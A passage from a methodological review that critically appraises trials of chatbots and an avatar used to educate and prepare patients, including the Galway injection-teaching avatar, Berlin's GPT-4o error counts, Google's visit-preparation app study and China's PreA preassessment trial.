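In Galway, Ireland, patients must attend a teaching session with a specialist nurse before starting weekly semaglutide injections for overweight or obesity. In *"Digital Clinicians" Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* (Coleman, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), 27 patients had this session with an animated avatar on an iPad and 16 had it with the nurse. The avatar had a face, a voice and a name, and it ran on a scripted chatbot rather than an LLM. Over 10 to 15 minutes, it explained the drug, showed videos of how to use the injection pen, and paused repeatedly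 to quiz the patient.

| Straight after the session | Digital clinician (27) | Nurse (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, median out of 12 | 10 | 8 |
| More than 90% satisfied | 12 (44%) | 15 (94%) |
| "Cares about you as a person", median out of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Not suspicious of the teacher's intentions, median out of 7 | 5 | 7 |

Patients taught by the avatar had higher knowledge but lower satisfaction and trust than those taught by the nurse, and all three differences were significant at P < 0.001. Median overall satisfaction and trust were 7 out of 7 in both groups, so the table shows the proportion of very satisfied patients instead. Nearly everyone taught by the nurse gave the top score, while many of those taught by the avatar gave a slightly lower one. The two groups were about equally confident in their teacher's knowledge and skills (P = 0.18), but differed on whether the teacher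 cared about them and meant well.

That is a comparison between groups. It doesn't show that the patients who learned most were the ones who trusted the avatar least.

Two extra correct answers out of 12 is about 17 points on a 100-point scale. That is a larger gain than older decision aids achieve over usual care, even though the control here was a specialist's own teaching. But much of the gain may come from the test, which the researchers wrote for this study. Its topics (drug name, drug class, how it works, side effects, technique, storage) closely follow the avatar's script, whereas a nurse may reasonably skip the drug class when a patient is nervous about needles. The avatar also quizzed patients on this material minutes before the test. Being quizzed helps people remember, so a nurse with a list of quiz questions might have done just as well.

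Coleman and colleagues had planned a non-inferiority trial with 28 patients per group. The main outcome was how confident patients felt, after two weeks, about injecting themselves. Many patients could not get the drug because of a worldwide semaglutide shortage, and the table of confidence results covers only 15 people, so the trial could not test non-inferiority. The researchers used minimisation, assigning each new patient to whichever group would keep the two most alike in age, weight, knowledge and confidence. Because assignment involved no chance after the first coin toss, staff could in principle work out where the next patient would go.

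Whether the avatar would free up the nurse is another matter. In this study the nurse saw every patient afterwards anyway.

### How often were the answers wrong?

Only a few researchers have counted the mistakes an LLM makes in conversations with real patients. The most careful count is in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin of 36 people who were about to have a hip replaced. A doctor explained the operation to all three groups of patients, then answered the first group's questions. For the other two groups, the doctor typed the questions into GPT-4o and read the answers aloud, word for word. One of these groups got plain ChatGPT, and the other got a version with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that drew on the hospital's own document of common questions. Doctors corrected any mistakes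 before the session ended.

| | Plain ChatGPT | ChatGPT with RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing an error | 15 of 39 (38%) | 5 of 52 (10%) |
| Mild | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 |
| Alarming | 1 | 2 |
| Average length of an answer | 283 words | 91 words |

One mild error was advice to sleep with a pillow between the legs, which modern surgical techniques have made unnecessary. In an alarming one, ChatGPT said a dislocated hip is X-rayed after the doctor moves the joint back into place. The X-ray has to come first to rule out a fracture.

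RAG clearly helped, but part of its advantage may come from its shorter answers. Plain ChatGPT wrote about 11,000 words in total and the RAG version about 4,800. Per thousand words, plain ChatGPT gave 1.4 faulty answers and the RAG version 1.1, a small difference. This measure is rough because a long answer with two errors counts only once. Asking plain ChatGPT to keep its answers short might have prevented a good share of its mistakes.

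Four of the five errors with RAG occurred when the hospital's document did not cover the question. The model answered anyway, although the doctor had instructed it to use only that document. A clinic can address this by adding the missing topics and testing whether the chatbot responds that it has no answer to questions outside the document.

Other counts are far lower. In Dongguan, the ChatGPT group must have received roughly 600 answers, so three errors is about one in 200. The same model, GPT-4o, made errors in 38% of its answers in Berlin. It is unlikely that the model was so much better at urinary stones than at hips. The Berlin doctors compared each answer with national guidance and their own hospital's procedures, and they counted outdated advice as an error. A laxer definition would not have counted the advice about the pillow. GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither figure is much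 of a guide to current chatbots, but the difference between them is a reason to check how errors were counted before believing an error rate.

It also matters when an error is caught. In Berlin, a doctor corrected the error during the session, and in Shanghai the plan was to catch errors before patients saw them. In Dongguan, experts reviewed the answers afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody monitored safety during the chats.

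The Berlin study provides little evidence about patients' opinions because the researchers did not randomise the patients. The first 12 saw only the doctor, the next 12 got plain ChatGPT and the last 12 got RAG. The paper's summary describes the RAG patients as more satisfied than the plain ChatGPT patients, but the researchers compared satisfaction before and after the questions within each group. It rose significantly in one group and not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups.

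They also asked patients to choose between better information from an AI, with no doctor involved, and poorer information from a doctor. All three groups slightly to moderately preferred the doctor. This preference was already about twice as strong in the plain ChatGPT group as in the RAG group before either group had used a chatbot.

### More contact for one group than the other

Most of these studies, like PEAR's trial in Singapore, gave one group a chatbot in addition to the clinician, which also gave that group extra attention.

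A pilot trial of consent for knee replacement in Guangzhou shows how hard it is to interpret results in such cases. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomised 60 patients and analysed 55. In the ChatGPT group, the surgeon shortened each of the patient's questions to 20 words or fewer, two assistants typed it into GPT-4, and the surgeon explained the reply. Average scores on the anxiety part of a standard hospital questionnaire fell from 13.5 to 10.5 in the ChatGPT group and from 13.4 to 12.8 in the control group (P = 0.04 for the difference between groups afterwards).

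The patients did not use the chatbot themselves. They watched three members of staff attend carefully to their questions, and that attention alone might have calmed them. Gan and colleagues did not record how long the consultations took, so the ChatGPT group may also have had much more of the surgeon's time. To separate the chatbot's effect from that of staff time and attention, the control group would need a consultation of the same length with the same number of staff, who could perhaps look up answers in the department's handbook.

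The Dongguan trial is the exception. Its chatbot and doctor sessions both lasted half an hour, and patients were less anxious with the doctor than with either chatbot. This hints that extra contact explains some of the chatbots' success in other trials, although one unusual trial is weak evidence. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) equalised contact differently. The trial was about how clinicians talk about AI and involved no chatbot, and the control group had a supportive conversation of the same length on other matters.

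Unequal contact can also make a chatbot seem to save more time than it does. *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian pilot with 18 men considering a vasectomy, reported visits of 7.7 minutes for men who had consulted ChatGPT first and 10.6 minutes for the others (P = 0.05). With nine men per group, the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from zero to almost six minutes. These visit times exclude the time the men spent with ChatGPT, which may not matter to the clinic but is part of the patient's preparation.

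Providers rated the ChatGPT users' understanding of the procedure higher, at 8.8 out of 10 against 6.7, but nobody tested the men themselves. The pilot may also not have been randomised. The paper describes it as randomised, but the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Utility of ChatGPT in Pre-vasectomy Counselling in an Office-based Setting*, lists a non-randomised study of a planned 40 men, with a ChatGPT account for those "interested in participating in the intervention group". If the men did choose their group, ChatGPT may have attracted those who like to read up beforehand, and they would probably have had shorter visits anyway.

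### Patients who know they have the new tool

Three of these trials are described as "single-blind". The outcome assessors in Dongguan, the doctors in Shanghai, and the operating surgeon, nurse and data collector in Guangzhou did not know which group each patient was in. Patients in all three trials knew their group when they filled in the questionnaires on anxiety and satisfaction.

The Guangzhou trial ran in the spring and summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was a novelty. On the day they went home, patients in the ChatGPT group rated their education before surgery at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 in the control group. They also rated their whole hospital stay higher, at 4.1 against 3.5. Some of the difference seems to reflect general goodwill towards a hospital that had offered something modern, since a few answers from GPT-4 can't have improved the food or the nursing. But the two groups' own ratings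 of their pain and knee function were almost identical, so the ChatGPT group was not just giving better marks to everything.

Knowing who taught them can bias patients towards the chatbot, because it is new, or against it, and the direction is hard to predict. The patients in Galway also knew which teacher they had, and they preferred the nurse. Some may have been polite about a person they expected to meet again, and others may have resented getting a cartoon instead of the nurse.

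A knowledge test is less exposed to this bias, but only the Galway researchers reported one as an outcome.

The next trial from Fudan avoids some of these problems. According to Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Patient Support in mHSPC*, the researchers plan to randomise 160 men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer at four hospitals, individually this time. The control group will use the same app without the AI for two weeks and then get access to it. The main comparison of anxiety is at two weeks, which suits a questionnaire that covers that period. But the version without the AI offers little beyond registration and surveys, so the control group will miss the educational material as well as the chatbot. These men will also know that they are waiting for access, and waiting may itself worsen an anxious person's scores.

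## A structured visit-preparation chatbot against a plain one: the Google Health app study

In several trials of teaching before surgery, patients with a chatbot got more attention than the control group. The Google Health app study largely avoided this problem by giving everyone a chatbot. Tan and colleagues compared a plain chatbot with one that ran on the same LLM but had detailed instructions for preparing people for a visit. More people felt prepared after using the structured chatbot than after using the plain one. But the analysis covers only a small fraction of the people randomised, and very few of them reported back after seeing a clinician.

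### Five steps and a plain alternative

Both chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's LLMs, and looked the same on the phone. People first chose whether they wanted help with questions and topics to raise, their medical history, or what to expect at the visit. They then typed freely while the chatbot kept a "prep sheet", a written summary that it updated with every reply.

The structured chatbot's instructions set out five tasks, with more or less time for each depending on what the person had chosen:

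1. Context: ask what kind of visit it is, what the problem is and which parts of the medical history matter.
2. Expectations: describe what will probably happen, such as questions the doctor may ask and tests they may order.
3. Information: answer general health questions and explain medical terms in plain language.
4. Agenda: suggest the questions most worth raising, including alternatives to a treatment and what to do if it fails.
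5. Summary: put all this on the prep sheet.

The first task was deliberately brief. Its purpose was to tailor the other four, and taking a full history remained the clinician's job.

The structured chatbot had two versions. The standard one asked one question at a time. The concise one kept its replies under about 70 words, sometimes grouped its questions and was meant to finish in 10 to 15 turns. Tan and colleagues combined the two versions in their main analysis.

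The control chatbot had instructions to respond as it normally would, stay on health topics and not give medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. If a man typed that he was seeing a surgeon about his knee, the plain chatbot might reply with some facts about knee pain and wait for his next message. The structured one would ask how long the knee has hurt, describe the likely examination and suggest that he ask the surgeon whether he could try physiotherapy first.

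The control chatbot also had to fill in the prep sheet, so it was not completely plain. Its instructions suggested headings such as "What to Expect at Your Appointment" and "Questions to Ask Your Doctor", so people in the control group could get a list of questions without requesting one. Someone using an ordinary chatbot at home would usually have to ask for that list, so the study may understate the structured chatbot's advantage over ordinary use.

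### What a chatbot can show as a control

This design tests the effect of the conversation's structure, not whether a chatbot is better than a leaflet, a question prompt list or nothing. People knew the app would assign them instructions at random but could not see those instructions, so they had little reason to feel they had received the worse version.

*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good control may have to match an LLM chatbot in appearance, interactivity, and the time and attention it involves. Otherwise an engaging chatbot can look effective only because the control is dull. The plain chatbot meets these requirements except possibly for time, since a chatbot that keeps asking questions may hold people's attention for longer.

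It is also unclear how much the plain chatbot helped. In the control group, 57% felt prepared, but the study did not measure how prepared they had felt before they opened the app.

A third group would have helped to settle this. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a structured therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no intervention. Depressive symptoms fell more with either chatbot than with no intervention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, control participants used the sources they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. A control group like that would show whether a visit-preparation chatbot improves on what patients already do.

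The benefit of structure may also depend on the task. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* describes a pilot in which a general-purpose LLM reduced symptoms of depression about as much as a chatbot built for mental health.

Google has since planned a trial with a group that gets no chatbot. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a comparison with standard practice in video consultations. Google's help page describes what appears to be the same trial, in which people either chat with an AI about their symptoms first or go straight to the clinician. The clinician also gets a summary of the chat, so any benefit may not come from the patient being better prepared.

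### From 5,960 people to 460 surveys

The researchers assigned four people to a structured chatbot for every one they assigned to the plain chatbot. The number of participants then fell at every stage.

| Stage | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | about 1,190 | about 4,770 | 5,960 |
| People who started | 321 | 1,335 | 1,656 |
| People in the analysis | 135 | 667 | 802 |
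| Their conversations | 141 | 725 | 866 |
| Conversations followed by a survey | 79 | 381 | 460 |
| Respondents who had seen a clinician by day 14 | 13 | 46 | 59 |

(The first row splits the total according to the planned ratio.)

Nearly three-quarters of the people randomised never started, although all of them had opted in. They were trying an experimental app feature and weren't paid, so many were probably just curious. Low uptake is also a problem in the field experiment across a Sichuan hospital.

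Kahan, White and colleagues (2023), in *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator*, show that leaving out people who never start gives a fair estimate of the effect on those who would start whichever group they were assigned to, provided that the assignment doesn't affect who starts. That condition is plausible here because the two chatbots looked the same from the outside. Of the 1,656 people who started, 321 were in the control group, reassuringly close to the roughly 331 expected from the planned ratio.

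The later exclusions are more worrying, because by then people had seen their chatbot's replies.

| Conversations | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 378 | 1,579 |
| Excluded: empty or not about health | 173 (46%) | 662 (42%) |
| Excluded: not started from the visit-preparation screen | 58 (15%) | 145 (9%) |
| Excluded: about a condition the study did not cover | 6 (2%) | 47 (3%) |
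| Analysed | 141 (37%) | 725 (46%) |

Of the people who started with the plain chatbot, 42% remained in the analysis, compared with 50% of those who started with a structured one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one trial in a hundred. Kahan and colleagues warn that a large difference of this kind may mean the groups are no longer comparable.

The chatbots' behaviour could have caused some of the difference. Someone who types "hello" may be more likely to carry on if the chatbot asks which doctor they are going to see than if it gives an equally vague reply. The study also excluded people whose main complaint concerned mental health, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy. A chatbot that asks more questions will uncover more of these complaints, so more of its users will be excluded.

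The second row of exclusions differs most between the groups, possibly because of another part of the app. Fitbit (2025) launched the feature with two functions, a symptom interview and visit preparation. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the groups also received different versions of the tool for judging how urgent symptoms are. The groups may therefore have reached the visit-preparation chatbot by different routes.

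Unequal dropout can bias a result in either direction. If the plain chatbot lost its least interested users, those who remained were unusually keen, and the study underestimates the benefit of structure. If people left because they already had a useful answer, the study overestimates that benefit.

By a rough calculation, if the control group had kept 46% of its conversations, as the other group did, it would have had about 33 more conversations and probably about 18 more surveys. In the actual surveys, 45 of 79 people in the control group felt prepared. The structured chatbot's lead would fall from 17 percentage points to 9 if all 18 extra people had felt prepared, and rise to 27 if none had.

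That calculation covers only the difference in how many people each group lost, and two groups can lose equal numbers but different kinds of people. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites an analysis in which trials using a "modified" intention-to-treat approach reported odds ratios about 20% more favourable to the treatment than trials using an ordinary one.

### Different visits, or different questions?

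The analysed groups were similar in age and sex but not in the visits they were preparing for. Specialist consultations accounted for 35% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 23% with the plain one, while visits to a primary care doctor about a new problem accounted for 12% and 22%, respectively. Differences this large would be unlikely if the groups were still effectively random samples of the same population.

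Some of the difference may arise because the researchers used an LLM to infer the type of visit from the conversation. Only the structured chatbot was instructed to begin by asking what type of doctor the person would see. If a woman told the plain chatbot about a new rash without mentioning that she was seeing a dermatologist, the LLM would probably record an ordinary primary care visit.

In a further analysis, Tan and colleagues adjusted for visit type, age, sex, disease area and the topics covered in the conversation. The structured chatbot's advantage remained significant for feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction, but not for confidence in making the most of the visit or wanting to use the tool again. Adjusting for topics may remove some of the real effect, because a structured chatbot helps people partly by bringing up topics they would not have raised.

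### More people felt prepared

Straight after the conversation, people answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, answers of 4 or 5 count as positive.

| Positive answers | Plain (79) | Structured (381) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% | 16.8 (5 to 29) |
| Knowing what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% | 14.3 (3 to 25) |
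| Confidence in making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% | 11.8 (1 to 23) |
| Tool satisfaction | 62.0% | 74.0% | 12.0 (0.4 to 24) |
| Wanting to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% | 10.8 (−0.5 to 22) |

Tan and colleagues report all five differences as significant. The intervals here come from a slightly different calculation, so the last one just includes zero.

About one more person in six felt ready with the structured chatbot, a respectable gain for a change only to the chatbot's instructions. The intervals are wide because only 79 conversations in the control group led to a survey, and the true gain could be as small as five percentage points.

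The combined result also hides some uncertainty about the two versions. With the standard version, 77% felt prepared, compared with 70% with the concise one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the standard version was significantly better than the control on four of the five questions and the concise version on none. The two versions did not differ significantly, so this is not good evidence that shorter replies are worse. But Tan and colleagues write that they reported the versions together because the results were similar, which suggests they decided this after seeing the data.

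All five questions ask for opinions, and nobody tested whether people knew more about their condition.

### What the clinicians thought of the conversations

Three experienced primary care doctors rated 272 of the 500 conversations in which the chatbot had covered everything the person wanted help with. They scored each of the five tasks from 1 to 5, and a conversation passed a measure only if every relevant task scored 4 or 5.

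| Conversations that passed | Plain (83) | Structured (189) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical safety | 96.4% | 93.7% | No |
| Appropriateness | 91.6% | 93.7% | No |
| Comprehensiveness | 50.6% | 67.2% | Yes |
| Fit with the patient's situation and goals | 90.4% | 98.9% | Yes |

The structured chatbot was more thorough than the plain one at four of the five tasks. The exception was the agenda, the task most like writing a question prompt list. The doctors rated the suggested questions as comprehensive in 89.0% of the structured chatbot's conversations and 88.5% of the plain chatbot's. However, the structured chatbot's questions fit the patient's circumstances better. Its users' greater confidence about what to ask therefore seems to have come from more relevant questions, or from talking them through, rather than from a fuller list.

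The scoring system probably favoured the structured chatbot because it was based on the five tasks that the researchers had written into that chatbot's instructions. The plain chatbot lost marks for omitting tasks it had not been told to do. The knowledge test in Galway was similarly based on the avatar's script.

The structured chatbot could still be modestly less safe than the plain one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about eight points worse to three points better. Of its 189 conversations, 12 failed on safety, and 11 scored too low at the context stage, where the doctors judged whether the chatbot had told people with alarming symptoms to seek care at once. This matters because people using such a tool may wait until their appointment to raise a worry.

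The doctors also identified five conversations, all from the concise version, that were thorough and well tailored but fell short on safety or appropriateness. Such conversations are particularly risky because they give a patient little reason to doubt them.

Only completed conversations received ratings, so these figures probably overstate how well both chatbots performed. More than 40% of conversations in each group ended early, and some people may have left because the chatbot repeated itself or misunderstood them.

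### Fourteen days later

The app invited people to a second survey two weeks after the conversation. The survey received 95 responses, 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician in the meantime.

Among these, 36 of the 46 people who had used the structured chatbot (78%) said the visit matched what the chatbot had told them to expect, compared with 9 of 13 in the control group (69%). In the structured chatbot group, 72% had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69% in the control group. With only 13 people in the control group, one different answer would change its percentage by nearly eight points. The confidence interval for the difference in raising topics runs from about 26 points worse with the structured chatbot to 31 points better, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

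The researchers would have needed about 290 people in each group who had already had their visit to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 80%. They also did not ask the clinicians how the consultations had gone. The study therefore provides good evidence about how people felt just after using the chatbot, but almost none about the consultation itself.

### When patients and clinicians disagree about the same conversation

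Some people completed the survey after a conversation that a doctor later rated. Tan and colleagues compared the two sets of scores using Spearman's correlation, which measures whether conversations that rank high on one score also rank high on the other. They found no significant correlation between any survey question and any clinical rating.

Nearly all the estimated correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3, so the link was weak, but the study does not establish that there was none. The researchers tested whether the correlations were stronger than 0.3, their threshold for a moderate link, not whether they differed from zero. If 150 conversations had both kinds of score, for example, an observed correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to pass that test. A real but modest link would therefore nearly always count as "not significant".

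The scores themselves also made a link hard to find. The doctors gave most conversations high marks, and every prep sheet got the maximum for safety, which left no variation to correlate with anything. Only one doctor rated each conversation, and patients answered one question on each topic, so both scores contain a good deal of noise. If half the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to:

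0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25

Tan and colleagues conclude that helpfulness to patients and clinical quality are independent. A safer conclusion is that the two are weakly related, as far as these scores can show. Their practical advice is still sound. Even with a correlation of 0.3, one score would account for only 9% of the variation in the other, so a patient's rating is a very poor guide to whether that particular conversation was medically good.

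This is because patients can judge whether a chatbot was clear, kind and relevant to their worries, but they usually can't tell that it left out a likely test or should have sent them to hospital. Doctors can spot these omissions but can't know whether the patient found the answer useful.

On average, patients and doctors both favoured the structured chatbot, though they did not favour the same conversations. Measuring only satisfaction would have led to the same choice of chatbot, but it would have missed the conversations that fell short on safety. In the Dongguan trial, patients were most satisfied with the only source of information that had recorded errors.

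Trials that report only satisfaction therefore show whether patients liked a chatbot, which matters because people won't use a tool they dislike. They also need to check separately what the chatbot told patients, and use a knowledge test to measure what patients learned.

### Google's funding and a late registration

Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and all the researchers worked at Google. They built both chatbots, chose the exclusions and wrote the scoring system. Neither chatbot was a competitor's, but Google had an obvious interest in showing that its preparation tool works. Tan and colleagues published both chatbots' instructions in full, so readers can judge how fair the control was.

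The researchers registered the study late, first submitting the registry entry on 13 April 2026, nearly five months after the study began and about a month before the study period ended on 15 May. Tan and colleagues give 19 November 2025 as the start date, while Syfrah's copy of the registry entry lists the first enrolment on 21 November.

Medical journal editors ask researchers to register a trial by the time the first participant consents, so that they cannot choose which outcomes to report after seeing the data. Under *Clinical Trials*, the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the registration date is the date the trial was first submitted to a registry, and ethics approval is not a substitute for registration. The Google study had ethics approval from the start. The paper gives its registration number but not the registration date, which is on the checklist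 in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

The entry lists one main outcome, people's own assessment of the experience, "such as satisfaction", which is broad enough to cover all five survey questions. It doesn't mention the clinicians' ratings or the 14-day survey. It gives a target of 40,000 participants and an expected completion date of 31 December 2026, whereas the paper covers 5,960 people up to mid-May.

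The late entry matters mainly for choices that could have changed the size of the result, such as combining the two versions, excluding more than half the conversations and ending the analysis in May. Tan and colleagues may have made some of these choices in advance, but no public record from before the study began can confirm it. Selective reporting of the survey is less of a concern, because all five questions favoured the structured chatbot.

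## A chatbot that takes the history and briefs the specialist: the PreA trial

The chatbots in Google's app study gave their notes only to the patient, but PreA (short for "preassessment"), an LLM chatbot, also sends a report to the doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA at two busy hospitals in western China. Consultations were more than a minute shorter with PreA, and patients found it easier to communicate with the specialist. But every patient who used PreA saw a specialist who had its report, so the trial cannot show whether these effects came from preparing the patient or briefing the doctor.

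### Built with 209 patients and staff

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with no referral letter. PreA is meant to provide one, after taking the history and suggesting diagnoses and tests.

Tao and colleagues built PreA on one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-4 models. They asked 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces to look for harmful, biased or confusing replies, and revised the chatbot's instructions in response. In a second round, another program simulated patients with low health literacy, using 300 invented cases that five doctors had checked.

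This feedback changed the chatbot. Local people wanted a short conversation, so PreA aims for 8 to 10 exchanges. Primary care doctors helped choose the questions that yield the most information. Specialists wanted to see the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

The researchers argue that this kind of co-design works better than training a chatbot on local consultations. They further trained a copy of the finished PreA on 515 recorded conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The copy reproduced some of the doctors' shortcomings. In 300 simulated cases, it failed to give a needed diagnosis 30% of the time and failed to suggest needed tests 39% of the time, and it became less friendly. The experiment shows that training on these recordings made PreA worse. Because both versions started as the co-designed chatbot, it doesn't show whether co-design had helped. Testing that would require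 a comparison with a version built without the patients and staff.

### What PreA tells the patient and the specialist

Patients, or relatives acting for them, speak or type to PreA on a phone. PreA asks about the problem and the patient's medical history, using simpler words if the patient seems to need them. It then offers one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. In a hypothetical case, it might tell a man with a three-week cough that asthma would explain why the cough is worse at night, but that never having wheezed is evidence against it. The researchers told patients to use anything PreA said for reference, not as a basis for treatment.

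The report for the specialist covers the patient's main complaint, symptoms, and medical and family history. It also includes suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment, and ends with a short summary. Specialists read it on the patient's phone just before the consultation. Tao and colleagues chose this so that nobody could paste the text into the clinical notes.

With this report, PreA does much more than educate patients. The researchers did not measure patients' knowledge, self-rated understanding or decisional conflict, so the trial does not show whether PreA works as a source of information.

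### Shorter consultations and better ratings

Between February and April 2025, the researchers approached people in the waiting rooms and randomised 2,138 of them to three equal groups. One group used PreA alone, one used it with help from a medical assistant, and one went to the consultation without it. The analysis covers 2,069 people and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. About 3% of each group dropped out or were removed, so the trial did not have the heavy and uneven losses of the Google app study.

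The participants were also more varied than those in most chatbot trials. Fifteen per cent had no more than primary schooling, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. About a fifth were relatives or other carers.

| Average result | PreA alone (691) | No PreA (689) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication (patient, 1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
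| Doctor's attentiveness (patient, 1–5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Doctor's personal regard (patient, 1–5) | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| Visit satisfaction (patient, 1–5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Care coordination (specialist, 1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

All these differences had P values below 0.001. The primary outcomes were consultation length, ease of communication and care coordination. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved was about 60 to 92 seconds. Consultations were shorter at both hospitals and across ages, incomes and education levels.

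The gain in ease of communication is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Patients also found doctors more attentive, even though they had less time with them. This may be because a doctor who already knows the story can spend the visit on the patient's worries instead of asking for dates and medicines. But goodwill towards the tool could also produce these scores. Patients knew their group, and those in the control group had agreed to try an AI tool and then did not get it. The four patient ratings in the table all rose by between 0.5 and 0.6 points, as one would expect if people who liked the tool rated everything a little higher.

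Tao and colleagues reply that the objective results agree with the ratings. That is reassuring about the consultation times, but shorter consultations don't show that the conversation was easier.

### Where the minutes went

| Average minutes | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with PreA | 3.51 | – |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
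| Specialist's total | 3.39 | 4.48 |
| Patient's total | 6.65 | 4.41 |

PreA saved the specialist about 65 seconds per patient, after subtracting the extra reading time. Patients spent over two minutes more in total, but this probably inconvenienced them little because they were already waiting, typically for about half an hour.

As with the consent conversations in Singapore and Germany, the value of a shorter visit depends on what doctors do with the time saved. Specialists in the PreA trial may have used it to see more patients. They saw 28.5 per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not take part. Tao and colleagues suggest that this 15% increase may understate PreA's potential, since at most two-thirds of a specialist's patients used the chatbot.

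That is doubtful, because each specialist saw an average of only about 12 PreA patients during the whole trial. If all 12 came in one shift, the specialist would have saved about 13 minutes, enough to see three more patients. If they came over several shifts, PreA could account for only part of the increase. The researchers also didn't randomise the specialists, and those who agreed to take part may already have been quicker.

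### With and without an assistant

Consultations averaged 3.17 minutes when an assistant had helped the patient use PreA and 3.14 minutes when the patient had used it alone. Patients' and specialists' ratings did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call the two groups equivalent and conclude that PreA can run on its own.

The PreA paper does not report an equivalence margin, but its data support the conclusion for consultation length. Its published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 15 seconds shorter with an assistant to 18 seconds longer, so any difference is small.

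The trial required participants to be able to manage a conversation on a phone, so this result applies to people who can do that. The assistants also offered patients technical support and told them that PreA looked like WeChat, the messaging app that Chinese hospitals already use for registration and payment. People who need more help than this may not do as well on their own.

### A full report compared with age and sex

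The most striking result in the trial is the specialists' rating of care coordination, which Tao and colleagues describe as a 113% increase. Specialists based this rating on how helpful they found the patient's report, which in the control group contained only the patient's age and sex.

A specialist could hardly find such a report helpful, so the low score of 1.73 is no surprise. The percentage exaggerates the contrast in another way, because it depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the increase would be about 270%. The score of 3.69 is more informative by itself, because it shows that specialists found PreA's reports fairly helpful on average.

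These specialists routinely received only the patient's age and sex, so the comparison is relevant to practice at the two hospitals. It doesn't show that the report needed an LLM, because a one-page form that patients filled in while waiting, or a few lines from a nurse, would also have been more useful than age and sex alone.

The specialists' reasons for liking PreA suggest that its report contributed a good deal. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses and 56 valued the history. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a review of AI tools that question patients before a visit, describes PreA as a broader intervention than history-taking, also because of the report's contribution.

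### Did the report steer the diagnosis?

A suggested diagnosis saves time, but it may discourage the specialist from considering others. To check for this, Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish the clinical notes of PreA patients from those of control patients, and it did little better than guessing. Specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in both groups. This is decent evidence that they did not copy PreA wholesale. These comparisons would not detect a specialist who occasionally accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA, because a few such cases would barely change the notes as a whole.

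The researchers also compared PreA's reports with the notes that specialists wrote afterwards. Where the specialist had recorded something, the two agreed more than 90% of the time on history, diagnosis and tests. But the specialists had the report before they wrote their notes and may have agreed partly because they had read it, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that PreA was accurate.

Experts then rated PreA's reports much higher than the specialists' notes, giving them 4.5 out of 5 for diagnosis against 2.5. These ratings mainly show that busy specialists write poor notes, because the comparison left out cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed, kept those in which the specialist had left the notes blank, and used some experts who had helped to refine PreA.

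### The prepared patient or the briefed doctor

PreA could have shortened the consultation in two ways. Patients who have just answered nine or ten questions may tell their story more clearly and have a better idea of what to ask. Specialists who have read the report can skip many of their own questions.

Most of the time saving seems more likely to have come from briefing the doctor than from informing the patient. Patients spent only three and a half minutes with PreA, mostly answering questions, so they had little time to learn anything. PreA's report gave the specialist the information they would otherwise have had to ask for.

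Trials that informed only the patient had mixed results for patients' ratings. In Hartford, five minutes with ChatGPT did not change visit satisfaction. But in Xi's study, neurosurgery patients who read plain-language summaries reported better interactions, even though their doctors received no new information. The Sichuan field experiment also gave patients a chatbot without sending the doctor a report. These trials can't establish how informing the patient affected ratings in PreA, because the clinics, patients and chatbots all differed.

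### What doctors and patients in Boston said about AMIE

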